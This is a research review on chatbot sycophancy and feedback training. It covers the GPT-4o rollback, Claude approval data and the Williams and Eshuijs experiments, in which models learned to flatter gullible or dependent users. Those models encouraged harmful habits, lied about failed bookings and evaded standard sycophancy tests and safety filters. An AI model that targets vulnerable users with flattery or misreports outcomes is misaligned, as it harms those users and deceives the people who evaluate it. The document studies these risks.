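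In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 1.26 million votes cast from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions stayed fixed. The most active 1% of voters cast 22% of the votes, while the rest averaged between two and three each. The voting records identify voters by network address, so an office could appear as one voter and one person as several.

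Within the same month, people who had already voted at least ten times were 2.56 percentage points more likely to reject both answers than less experienced voters, against an average of about 17%. The same voters also became more likely to reject both answers, by 1.9 points a month. If they did so partly because they noticed flattery, that would support premise 1, but the records contain no text from the conversations to check this. Voters might equally have learned to spot mistakes, or have come to expect more after seeing better models.

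This harshness may also have little effect on training. The reward formula described earlier uses choices between two answers, and a vote against both expresses no preference between them. When voters did choose one answer, they picked the stronger model about as often in August 2024 as in January. A developer could use the rejections in other ways, such as to decide whether an answer is good enough to train on, but Chen and colleagues warn that the standard for such judgements changes from month to month.

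About 86% of the votes followed a single exchange, so they rarely reflect flattery that builds up over a long conversation. Caoui found that voters preferred positive answers to neutral ones and strongly disliked negative or tentative ones. A positive answer needn't be flattering, but the finding gives little reason to think that these self-selected voters guard against flattery.

### Expert testers and volunteers

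Expert testers fit premise 2 best because companies choose them for their knowledge or experience, though their expertise may be in something other than flattery. In its report on GPT-4, which Chalkidis quotes, OpenAI said its way of finding researchers probably favoured risks "top of mind in academic communities and at AI firms".

Not all testers are specialists. Anthropic says it also uses workers from data-work platforms to probe its models for safety problems. Testers only advise, so managers can overrule them, as OpenAI's managers did before releasing the update that made GPT-4o flattering.

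There is little evidence about who signs up to try unreleased models. ShareLM, a browser extension from Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, is a comparable scheme for ordinary chatbot use, in which volunteers donate and rate their own conversations for open research. An optional form asks for age, country and gender but not for knowledge of AI, and in 2024 Don-Yehiya and colleagues said the extension still didn't have many users. LMArena's voters can also encounter unreleased models, but they don't have to volunteer for that and may not realise it.

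### AI judges and what they miss

When an AI judge grades answers against written rules, people contribute their judgement mainly by writing those rules. Chalkidis concludes that the developers' own teams most likely chose the training aims in every project he examined, though about half of the projects don't say so. Premise 2 is therefore easy to accept for the rule-writers, who build AI for a living. An AI judge using their rules can also grade replies to people whom no expert tester would meet.

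But an AI judge can miss faults that a user has noticed. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) took answers to 500 difficult requests, many of them about software, maths and logic. They made four copies of each answer and put a different kind of error in each, such as reversing cause and effect or leaving out an essential detail. A model then revised every copy twice, once with a simulated user comment that explained how to fix the error and once without. Google's Gemini 3 Flash fixed 95.6% of the errors with the comment and 86.3% without. The much smaller Qwen3-8B fixed 77.9% and 42.7%.

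The researchers then asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to judge which revision was better. In some cases Gemini 3 Flash had fixed the error only with the comment, so only one of the two revisions was correct. The judge preferred the correct one in 54.6% of these cases; in the rest it chose the wrong one or called a tie. It almost always preferred an original answer to its faulty copy, so it could evidently recognise an error when the two answers were otherwise nearly identical, but it often missed the error when they differed in other ways. The researchers found that revisions made without a comment changed style more often and substance less often, and they think the judge favoured those changes in style.

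Some of the judge's failures seem to come from gaps in the models' knowledge. When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen's revisions, it picked the right one 87.7% of the time for errors it could have fixed unaided, but 72.2% of the time for errors it would have needed the comment to fix. A user's complaint is therefore most valuable where the model is weakest, which is also where an AI judge is least likely to detect that the complaint helped.

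The researchers repeated the test with 1,000 complaints from real conversations. The judge preferred the corrected answer in 34% of the relevant cases for Gemini 3 Flash and 54% for Qwen. These results are less certain because an AI also decided which answers counted as corrected. On a sample of real cases, its decisions agreed only weakly with a human's (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement).

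*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) had described users' comments as noisy training material. Don-Yehiya and colleagues reply that the earlier researchers used a reward model to compare the revised answers, and that it probably had the same blind spot as the judge Don-Yehiya's team used.

Neither side tested flattery. Don-Yehiya and colleagues excluded positive feedback and used a model to remove complaints that seemed to reflect personal preference, so they might have discarded objections to excessive praise. People also complain only about problems they notice, and the man in the birthday example had not noticed the problem.

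AI judges might be less likely than people to favour answers that agree with them. Petrova and colleagues cite research in which people preferred answers that shared their views and were less sensitive to errors, while advanced language models gave more weight to correctness. A developer who replaced users' ratings with an AI judge could therefore lose some useful corrections but also reward the model less for telling people they are right.

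### Whether skilled or ordinary users dominate

The published record doesn't establish that either skilled or ordinary users dominate. None of these sources gives AI-literacy test scores for the people in any channel, and the only detailed figures on AI background are self-reports from the 2023 survey. Outsiders also can't tell how much each channel counts. Chalkidis found no total for the human comparisons behind recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and a million thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings could matter more or less than the judgements of a few dozen specialists, depending on how the company weights them.

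A company could settle much of this privately by giving a short AI-literacy test to a random sample of its users and a sample of the people whose ratings it trains on, then comparing the scores. It would need to weight each rater's score by the number of ratings they supplied, because an unweighted average could look ordinary even if a small, knowledgeable group provided most of the data.

The evidence on users' own ratings better supports a narrower claim, that frequent users have more influence than occasional ones. But frequent use is a poor guide to knowledge. Counting clicks wouldn't distinguish a programmer who consults a chatbot all day from a lonely man who confides in it every night. Some of the extra influence could therefore belong to people who have come to depend on being flattered.

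## What approval ratings reveal about flattery

Premise 4 of the argument is that raters can penalise only what they encounter and dislike, so how much flattery remains after training depends on how people feel about it. If most users disliked being flattered, training on their ratings would remove flattery from a model without anyone having to identify it as a problem.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

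In April 2025, OpenAI prepared an update to GPT-4o that combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. They included fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI later explained that these clicks are often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour the more agreeable answer. The company's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user feedback probably made the problem worse.

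Suppose a plain reply scores 1 point higher than a flattering one on the main signal, but 1.5 points lower on users' clicks. If the main signal gets 70% of the weight and clicks get 30%, the plain reply wins by 0.25 points. If the two are weighted equally, the flattering reply wins by 0.25 points, although the scores have not changed.

The update generally did well on fixed sets of test questions, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. However, none of the tests that OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy, and its research on related problems, such as emotional reliance, was not yet part of that process. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed those impressions against the favourable results and released the update because users had responded well.

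The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was behaving badly. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives along with a user's messages. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI said the withdrawn model had flattered people and also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects some of the users' reports. In one, ChatGPT praised a business plan to sell excrement on a stick. In another, a user described stopping their medication and hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them for "speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully".

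The episode is weaker evidence about thumbs-up ratings than it first appears, because OpenAI changed several things at once and did not report how the model behaved without the new signal. Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, wrote that the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects, so some of the flattery may have come from that message rather than from training. The A/B test is better evidence for premise 4, because it shows how people responded to the finished model, whatever made it flattering. But they may have liked it for its other improvements, and OpenAI's account gives no figures for how much they liked it.

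### What the testers and the public noticed

Some of the testers, who were experienced model designers, sensed a problem that the automated tests and the A/B test had missed, which suggests expertise can help. But they didn't identify it as sycophancy, and a vague impression is hard to act on. If a tester had reported that the model praised every plan she described, OpenAI could have checked this in an afternoon by giving the model 50 bad plans.

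It is also unclear how good the testers' judgement was, because OpenAI described only one update. If testers feel uneasy about half of all new models, including harmless ones, their unease before this release was weak evidence of a problem. Assessing their judgement requires knowing how often they flag harmful models and how often they flag harmless ones, and OpenAI published neither rate. The company was also looking back after a public failure, so it had reason to remember the warnings that proved right.

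OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests looked good. Georgetown Law noted that, as of July 2025, the company had not published technical details of its fixes or arranged for outsiders to verify them.

Users quickly complained in public, even though OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle and had not announced it in advance. Their complaints are compatible with the favourable A/B test. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users. If one in 10,000 had complained publicly, there would have been 50,000 complaints, enough to attract wide news coverage. A test on 100,000 users would have included about ten such people, too few to noticeably affect an average.

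The outcry shows that some users recognised the flattery, but not that most did. Once people had posted the worst examples, others could recognise the same habit in their own conversations. Users in an A/B test can't easily learn from each other in this way, because they don't normally know who else has the new model.

User feedback also helped to end the episode. OpenAI was monitoring this feedback, early usage and internal signals over the weekend before the rollback. People can evidently dislike flattery when it is crude enough, and their feedback then counts against it.

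### Approval of potentially harmful conversations

Sharma and colleagues examined whether people also approve of conversations that could harm them. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, and they sampled more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Automated classifiers flagged those with moderate or severe potential for three kinds of distortion:

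- **Beliefs:** Claude might confirm a user's suspicion that relatives are spying on them.
- **Value judgements:** a user might let Claude decide whether a partner is a bad person.
- **Actions:** Claude might write every message in a courtship, with the user sending them word for word.

For each kind, the researchers compared the share of ratings that were thumbs-up with the share for all rated conversations. They then did the same for conversations containing signs that the distortion had actually happened.

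| What might be distorted | Approval where there was potential for distortion | Approval where it appeared to have happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgements | Above average | Well below average |
| Actions | Above average | Well below average |

The difference in the last column fits premise 4. People who had adopted a false belief still approved, presumably because the belief seemed true to them. People whose judgements or actions had been distorted often expressed regret. Some had sent a message that Claude had drafted and then felt that "it wasn't me". These people had noticed the harm and disliked it, so they could penalise it in their ratings.

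But some of this difference follows from how the researchers identified harm. Signs of a distorted judgement or action often included regret, and people who express regret are likely to be dissatisfied. The researchers identified a distorted belief when the user accepted something false from Claude, and people who accept what a chatbot tells them are likely to be satisfied. The result would be more informative if the researchers had identified harm without relying on what the user said in the same conversation. The ratings also can't reflect regret that comes later, such as when someone rates a conversation and sends a message drafted in it a week afterwards.

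The higher approval for potentially harmful conversations has other possible explanations. The classifiers looked partly for users who handed their decisions to Claude, and people who do that may tend to approve of its answers anyway. The researchers also point out that nobody knows how the same user would have rated a different reply. A man who gave a thumbs-up to a reply confirming his suspicions might have liked a kind but candid one just as much. Users also choose whether to rate a conversation, so those who do are a poor sample of Claude's users.

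Differences in subject matter are a less likely explanation. People might give more thumbs-up when discussing relationships than when trying to fix a program, which would raise approval for the conversations most likely to be flagged. But Sharma and colleagues found consistent patterns across subjects. They also reasonably point out that approval was not lower than average, as it should have been if users had recognised these distortions and disliked them.

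The mix of rated conversations may also be changing. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose during the year, especially around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. The researchers consider several explanations, one of which is that better models make fewer basic mistakes, so fewer people click to report them. Conversations with emotionally involved users would then make up more of the feedback, even if such users were no more common than before.

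Because companies combine users' approval with other criteria in training, Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model (another name for a reward model) trained to give higher scores to helpful, honest and harmless answers. With Claude's help, they wrote 360 prompts designed to invite harmful replies, and they generated 32 replies to each. They then selected the reply the model scored highest from progressively larger sets of those replies. If the model had favoured harmful replies, they would have become more common among the selected replies as the sets grew.

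The share of harmful replies barely changed. The preference model scored them lower than the raw thumbs-up data would suggest, so the other criteria may have offset some of the users' approval. But it didn't penalise them consistently, and training a model only on its scores would have done little to stop it writing them. The prompts were artificial, and the AI grader was sometimes inconsistent in deciding which replies were harmful.

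### When people can compare

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports an experiment that makes the comparison missing from the thumbs-up data. Each of 500 people had short conversations with three chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, then chose which they would most like to keep talking to. The sycophantic chatbot was the choice of 54.6%. The rest split fairly evenly between the other two (the reported test statistic implies 125 votes for one and 102 for the other). The order in which people met the chatbots made no detectable difference.

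Participants who chose the sycophantic chatbot were especially likely to say it had understood them best. They were no more likely than the others to say the chatbot they chose had given the most useful advice. So they may have known, at least in part, what they were choosing. Those who chose the challenging chatbot more often said its advice was the most objective.

Naveed and Fain compared how reliable a chatbot is with how much people like it. They used system prompts to create three versions of GPT-5.4-mini, one that put accuracy first, one mildly sycophantic and one strongly sycophantic, and kept the default model as a fourth. All four did about equally well on a test of general knowledge, but their final accuracy differed greatly in another test, in which a simulated user repeatedly pushed them to abandon their answers to factual questions.

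In a separate study, 200 people each discussed three policy proposals, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions and rated that version on five-point scales. The table shows how much higher each of the other versions scored than the accuracy-first version, after adjusting for differences such as people's initial opinions.

| Version | Final accuracy under pressure | Respectfulness | Satisfaction |
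|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 81.9% | – | – |
| Default | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

People also trusted the accuracy-first version 0.52 points less than the default, but they didn't rate either sycophantic version significantly higher than the default. A company that trained on such ratings would have a reason to make a blunt model more agreeable, but little reason to make the default even more sycophantic. But if the company had released the version that gave up nearly all its correct answers, the ratings would hardly have revealed the problem.

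The accuracy scores came from separate tests, and people discussing a four-day week had no reference answers to check for mistakes, so they weren't knowingly rejecting accuracy. They may also have disliked the accuracy-first version's manner. It was instructed to be respectful, but also to keep replies brief, skip unnecessary praise and point out flawed assumptions even when nobody had asked. Naveed and Fain say they cannot separate the effect of disagreement from that of tone, so a version that disagreed warmly might have done much better.

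People may have disliked the accuracy-first version partly because it made them doubt their opinions. They became less confident in 13.9% of discussions with it, compared with 3.6% with the default, although the difference across all four versions was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests. Losing confidence in an opinion is rarely pleasant, though it can be useful if the opinion rested on weak reasons.

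Exactly half of the participants said they used chatbots daily. Naveed and Fain didn't compare daily users' ratings with those of other participants, and the sample was too small for a comparison to reveal much. They would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the two groups' penalties for the accuracy-first version's lack of respect differed by about 0.7 points, nearly as much as the overall average penalty. Cheng and colleagues did check for an effect of AI use in their preprint on quarrels. Participants were 13% more inclined to use the affirming model again, and no trait the researchers measured, including AI use, significantly changed how much affirmation improved people's view of the model.

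Another experiment found a similar gap between what people enjoy and what makes them think. Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* ("It is people who choose agreeable AI"), describes a study by Hall and Hart in which 438 people each discussed their own relationship problem with a validating chatbot, a challenging one or a popular model with no special instructions. People who got the validating chatbot enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. Those who got the challenging one felt they had learned more and wrote longer messages that explored their ideas in greater depth.

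The ordinary model had much the same effects as the validating one, which fits Naveed and Fain's finding that people already liked the default about as much as a sycophantic version. But as Lee points out, the experiment covered one conversation on one kind of problem. It measured whether people felt they had learned, not whether they made better decisions, and a chatbot that challenges people might earn more trust over several months.

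### The flattery that readers penalise

An overall rating can hide the fact that a reader liked one part of a reply and disliked another. Rehani and colleagues developed a scale that measures excitement, obsequiousness and uncritical agreement separately, so it shows which of them people mark down. The table shows how each aspect correlated with readers' other ratings of the chatbot in two of the team's studies, each with just over 290 participants. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relationship.

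| Aspect of sycophancy | Trust in the chatbot | Intention to use it | Perceived quality of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excitement | 0.24, 0.25 | 0.29, 0.32 | 0.26, 0.26 |
| Uncritical agreement | −0.01, 0.02 | 0.01, 0.07 | −0.08, 0.00 |
| Obsequiousness | −0.26, −0.34 | −0.18, −0.23 | −0.27, −0.33 |

These reactions largely cancel out in the combined sycophancy score, whose correlation with intention to use the chatbot was −0.01 in both studies. A researcher with only that score might wrongly conclude that people don't care about sycophancy.

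Uncritical agreement looks neutral in the table, but it often came with obsequiousness, which people disliked. The published correlations make it possible to estimate the correlation between agreement and trust with obsequiousness and excitement held constant. It is weak but positive, at 0.18 in one study and 0.14 in the other. Readers seem to trust a chatbot slightly more when it agrees with the user, as long as it isn't fawning.

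Training on ratings like these would tend to remove praise like "What a brilliant question!" without discouraging the model from accepting a user's mistaken account of a quarrel. Goedecke expects a similar result from training on experienced users' judgements.

Rehani and colleagues suggest that users may be less critical than these observers, because agreement with what one already believes can seem like good sense. If so, users' ratings would penalise obsequiousness less than the observers' ratings did.

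### Approval as evidence of a benefit

These results don't prove that people are wrong to approve of validation. Someone who has had a terrible day may want comfort, and in Lee's view, a chatbot that begins by challenging her could be accurate but cruel. She is the best judge of whether she feels comforted. On this view, a thumbs-up records a real benefit, and a company that ignored it would be imposing its own idea of what people should want.

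Some of the evidence supports this reply. People who had tried the alternatives still preferred the sycophantic chatbot, mainly because they felt understood. Being challenged also doesn't always improve people's work. In Naveed and Fain's other study, 198 people wrote emails and revised them with feedback from one of the four versions. Those who used the accuracy-first version added about 15 words on average, compared with 9 for the default, but an AI grader found no significant difference in the quality of the final emails. However, the tasks were simple and most participants rated their English as advanced, so there may have been little to improve.

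The right amount of encouragement may also vary from person to person. Researchers described by MIT IDE, a centre that studies the digital economy, hope to find the level of sycophancy that suits each user. They suggest that an unconfident new employee might need more encouragement, while an experienced manager might prefer facts without praise. They have yet to show that this works. Their approach also assumes that extra encouragement wouldn't make the advice worse, which matters most for a new employee who can't yet tell good advice from bad.

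Approval is good evidence that a person enjoyed a reply or felt understood, but much weaker evidence that the reply left them with accurate beliefs. For example, Claude users who had apparently accepted false beliefs still gave their approval.

Enjoyment and harm can come from different parts of a reply. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes the last of Rathje and colleagues' three experiments on political conversations. People enjoyed the sycophantic chatbot mainly because it validated them, but their attitudes became more extreme mainly because it gave them a one-sided selection of facts. A chatbot could therefore acknowledge why someone holds an opinion and still give the evidence against it. Rehani and colleagues' results also suggest that a chatbot can be warm while challenging the user. Chatbots told to challenge the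 user scored about 3.5 out of 5 for excitement, not far below the score of about 4 for those told to flatter.

Personal quarrels are harder because the validation itself can do harm. Telling the man in the birthday example that his tiredness was understandable might comfort him without hurting his sister, but telling him that he had done nothing wrong could make him less willing to apologise. Both statements validate him, and a thumbs-up doesn't distinguish between them. A more specific question sometimes can, as the question about alternatives did in Bo and colleagues' debugging experiment.

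## How training on feedback can single out a susceptible minority

A model that can tell its users apart can learn to flatter only those who reward flattery, as in the earlier example of experienced and inexperienced raters. This can happen even when these users are a tiny minority, and other people may never see the flattery.

Suppose people ask a chatbot about plans that would harm them, such as gambling with their savings, and 2% of these users are gameable. Honest advice gets a thumbs-up from 60% of gameable users and 60% of everyone else. Harmful validation, which encourages the plan, gets a thumbs-up from 90% of gameable users and 20% of everyone else.

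| What the model does | Approval from the gameable 2% | Approval from the other 98% | Average approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validates everyone | 90% | 20% | 21.4% |
| Is honest with everyone | 60% | 60% | 60.0% |
| Validates only gameable users | 90% | 60% | 60.6% |

The targeting model, which validates only gameable users, wins by only 0.6 points. An A/B test would need about 100,000 ratings of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain that small. The test would therefore give the company little reason to choose the targeting model, but no reason to reject it.

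Training can still produce this strategy because it compares replies within similar conversations. Validation scores 30 points higher than honesty with gameable users and 40 points lower with everyone else. A model that can tell the two groups apart can therefore learn to validate gameable users and be honest with the rest.

A reviewer who reads 100 random conversations will come across two gameable users on average, and has about a 13% chance of coming across none. Random checks can therefore work if she recognises the problem when she sees it. But gameable users also ask about recipes and spreadsheets, and if only one in 50 of their conversations involves a harmful plan, her chance of missing the behaviour altogether rises to 96%. A panel of skilled users would never see it in their own conversations, however many they held, as long as the model recognised that they preferred honesty.

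Real preference data contain a similar contrast between the average conversation and particular ones. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined votes from Chatbot Arena, the comparison site later renamed LMArena. Voters chose the more agreeable answer 8.6 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. When the user had made a mistaken claim about morality or relationships, the gap was 23.4 points. But in a dataset from annotators in five countries, the less agreeable answer to such claims was preferred by 2.3 points. The figures are broken down by kind of claim, not kind of voter, so they can't be used to tell whether a gameable minority was voting.

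### The 2024 experiment

Williams and colleagues tested whether a model would learn this kind of targeting through training. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained chat model from Meta, and built four settings in which a harmful reply could please the user.

| Setting | The simulated user's situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants approval for a habit such as drinking, gambling or stealing | Encourage the habit |
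| Booking | Asks for a flight, hotel, event or restaurant booking, which fails because of an error the user can't see | Claim that the booking had worked, or steer the user away from making it |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something risky for the first time | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users went ahead |
| Politics | Asks a question that reveals a political opinion | Agree strongly, even with extreme opinions |

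Another AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote about 130,000 opening situations. Llama replied to them, and a language model playing the user rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, and trained Llama on both. They repeated the process with the updated model until the ratings levelled off.

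At first, every simulated user was gameable. The original model gave almost no harmful replies except in the advice setting, but it learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds of training. The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by adding users who preferred honest help.

The model could distinguish the two groups by a profile that came with each message, like the notes some chatbots keep about their users. The profile gave the person's name, age, job, problem and character traits. The traits implied that gameable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that the others were independent.

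The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in gameable users while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even when only 2% of users were gameable, and the effect showed little sign of weakening as their share fell.

In one comparison, the researchers gave a trained model two profiles of the same man, a restaurant owner three days off methamphetamine who asked whether to take a little to get through his shifts. When his profile described him as dependent on the chatbot's guidance, the model told him to take it. When it described him as open to other ways of managing stress, the model warned him about relapsing and offered to help him find alternatives.

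The researchers had told this model to write out its reasoning before replying. The reasoning usually justified harmful advice as good for the user, so a reviewer who read it might have seen what looked like concern for them.

### What the tests and remedies missed

Williams and colleagues then gave the trained models two standard sycophancy tests and a test of toxic language. One sycophancy test measured whether a user's stated belief changed a model's answer to a quiz question. The other measured whether a model judged a poem or argument more favourably when the user said they liked it or had written it. Scores often barely changed, even for models trained entirely on gameable users. The therapy model trained with 2% gameable users scored no differently from the original model. The tests contained no profiles of dependent users, so they were unlikely to trigger the behaviour.

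Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data didn't help much, even when they made up three-quarters of it. But it improved the models' scores on the standard tests, so a developer relying on those tests could have thought the remedy had worked.

The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often reduced the harm, but none of the four versions they tried was clearly best. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter removed most of the harmful conversations, but the model learned harmful behaviour from the borderline cases that remained. In the booking setting, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and instead learned to talk users out of booking, such as by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather. The filter missed much of this, even though the researchers had told it that the user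 couldn't see the error.

### How clear the signs have to be

The simulated users are the experiment's most obvious weakness. The researchers instructed a language model to reward validation, so the results can't show that real people rate replies this way. In the advice setting, they also arranged for risky choices to turn out well for the user, which they admit is unrealistic. They argue that targeting requires only a small share of real users to reward harmful replies. The size of that share is a separate question, but the 2% result means a company can't dismiss the risk just because most of its users give sensible feedback.

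A profile that all but calls someone gullible is also an unusually clear sign. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with other signs, this time with half of the users gameable:

- **Messages only:** with no profile, but clear signs in what the user wrote, the model learned to target gameable users faster than before. The researchers suspect that the word "gullible" had made it more careful.
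- **Subtle messages:** when the two groups wrote similar messages, the model struggled to tell them apart after one exchange but had no trouble after two.
- **Identical openings:** when the groups could differ only in their later messages, 75% of conversations with gameable users were harmful, and so were 20% of those with other users.
- **Favourite colour:** when gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, the model learned to use that difference, although it has nothing to do with gullibility.

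The colour result shows that a model can exploit vulnerability without any concept of it, using only a cue that correlates with favourable ratings.

But these tests can't show that subtle signs are enough to target a very small group. In the invented example, validating a user raises the expected reward only if the chance that the user is gameable exceeds 57%. When half of all users are gameable, a sign that is slightly more than a third more common among them than among other users is enough. When 2% are gameable, the sign must be about 65 times as common among them. An explicit note that someone is gullible might be that reliable, but a slightly needy tone wouldn't be.

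The 2% result therefore depended on clear signs, while the results with subtler signs came from a population where gameable users were common. The researchers didn't test subtle signs with a small minority of gameable users. Several weak signs could still add up to a strong one over a long conversation, or in a profile that a chatbot has built over months.

Another limit is that the model learned mainly from the ratings of the people it was talking to. When a paid annotator judges a reply to a stranger's message, the model has no information about the annotator, so it can learn only what pleases annotators in general, not how to exploit that person's weaknesses. Williams and colleagues point out that this protection disappears when annotators rate their own conversations, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did in 2022.

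### Follow-up tests on other models

Training on gameable users can make larger models more harmful too. Williams and colleagues found this effect in Google's Gemma 2 models, including a version with 27 billion parameters, over three times as many as Llama-3-8B. But those tests didn't include the 2% minority.

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, adapted three of the four settings and trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half of the simulated users were gameable, and the researchers measured how much more harmfully each model treated them than the other users.

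Larger models exploited gameable users less in the therapy setting (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation) but more in the advice and politics settings (0.81 and 0.72). In one advice example, an aspiring fashion model seeking approval asked whether to start smoking to stay thin, and the chatbot told her she would be a fool not to try. When a cautious new parent said they had considered smoking to relieve stress, the chatbot suggested healthier ways to cope.

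In the therapy setting, the chatbot could recognise a gameable user from a profile that explicitly described the vulnerability. In the other settings, it had to infer from the user's writing how much they wanted approval or how fixed their opinions were.

To find out what caused the reversal, Eshuijs and colleagues changed the advice setting step by step until it resembled the therapy one. When they told the chatbot that it was a therapist, larger models no longer exploited users more than smaller ones did. Larger models became safer than smaller ones, as in the original therapy setting, only after the researchers had also stated users' vulnerability outright and removed the differences in writing style. This suggests that more capable models are better at responding cautiously to an explicit warning, but also better at detecting and exploiting a wish for approval. If so, testing a model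 only on users whose vulnerabilities are openly described could make it look safer than it is.

Safety training before the experiment also reduced exploitation. Two models with about 7 billion parameters and no such training exploited therapy users about as much as the smallest chat models did, while chat models with about 7 billion parameters showed little or none.

The training method may have helped that protection last. Williams and colleagues picked the best- and worst-rated conversations from a large pool, so a rare harmful reply could enter training if the user rated it highly. Eshuijs and colleagues had each model write five replies to the same message and learn from the differences in their scores. If all five were safe, training had no harmful reply to reinforce.

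Models could also earn high ratings from gameable users without exploiting them. In the therapy setting, several larger models scored highly with much less harmful replies, and asking the user questions tended to raise the score. In the invented example, the incentive to validate gameable users would disappear if a kind, honest reply also won 90% approval from them. The danger is therefore greatest when users give high ratings only to replies that tell them they are right.

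Most of the seven safety tests compared didn't predict which models would become exploitative. A sycophancy test did predict this in the advice setting, where models that were more sycophantic before training were much more likely to exploit users afterwards. The models' initial replies didn't reliably predict later exploitation. Three models from the same family began with no measurable exploitation in the therapy setting but differed widely in how much they exploited users after training.

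These findings support the claim that training can make models treat gameable users worse, but they don't replicate the result for a 2% minority. The experiment again used ratings simulated by a language model, and a second language model agreed poorly with the first.

### Training on real users' reactions

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is a rare published account of training on reactions from real users. It describes how Meta's researchers used the heart emoji that people can attach to replies from the company's Meta AI chatbot. People attached hearts to only about 0.1% of messages. The researchers trained a reward model to predict those hearts, then trained versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on its scores, together with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety.

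In a live A/B test, the version that gave hearts the most weight received about 1,280 hearts per million messages, 28% more than the version that ignored them, which received about 1,000. The largest increases came in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The model had become more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions, and its helpfulness score fell by 16%.

The model also learned to end conversations unnecessarily, because people often gave hearts to friendly farewells. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%.

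This partly answers the objection that the 2024 experiment relied too heavily on user ratings, because very sparse approval changed a large commercial model even though training also rewarded helpfulness and safety. But Han and colleagues didn't test whether the model treated vulnerable users differently. More hearts in conversations about relationships could mean that users liked a warmer tone, or that the model had learned to tell them what they wanted to hear.

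The researchers could find the goodbyes easily by searching for a single word. OpenAI learned of GPT-4o's flattery quickly because so many users saw it. Flattery aimed at a small group would produce fewer complaints, especially if its recipients liked it. A lack of public reports is therefore only weak evidence that no company has accidentally trained a model to flatter a small group.

Williams and colleagues note that the best-known examples up to 2023 of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm came from platforms known to train on user feedback or engagement. These cases suggest that the training was the cause but can't establish it, since a model could give such replies without it. To find out, researchers would need to compare the model's replies to vulnerable users and to others, before and after the feedback training.

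### What chatbots know about their users

Commercial chatbots now have many of the cues that the 2024 experiment supplied artificially. According to *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026), assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude save facts about a user and commonly insert them as text at the start of later conversations. The researchers tested 18 models on neutral questions accompanied by saved notes about a user's beliefs or identity. The median model gave an inappropriately agreeable reply in 97% of test cases. That figure is weak evidence about everyday use, because the researchers had searched for combinations of notes and questions that would make models fail.

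Tests with real conversations give a better idea of the effect. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of chatbot conversations from 38 American students. They gave models an account of a personal conflict from Reddit, with or without a summary of one student's chats, and measured how often the reply found no fault with the person asking.

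The summaries increased this kind of agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini, but made no significant difference for GPT-5.1. Some of the increase may have little to do with the particular user, since Gemini also became 9% more agreeable after artificial conversations that didn't come from any of the students.

The same study found clearer signs of adaptation in explanations of political topics. The explanations reflected students' opinions more closely only when the model had correctly inferred those opinions from earlier chats. The difference was a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale.

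Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested adaptation with invented users. They wrote messages for particular characters and placed a short profile of the character before each message. Adding the profile raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different character had little effect, so the increase depended on how well the profile matched the message. The effect was also smaller when a long, unrelated conversation separated the profile from the message.

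Models can pick up cues from the message itself. When given no user profile, they agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14.0% from those who seemed open to it. Earlier research cited by Klem and Peters also found that sycophancy varied with users' language and demographic characteristics.

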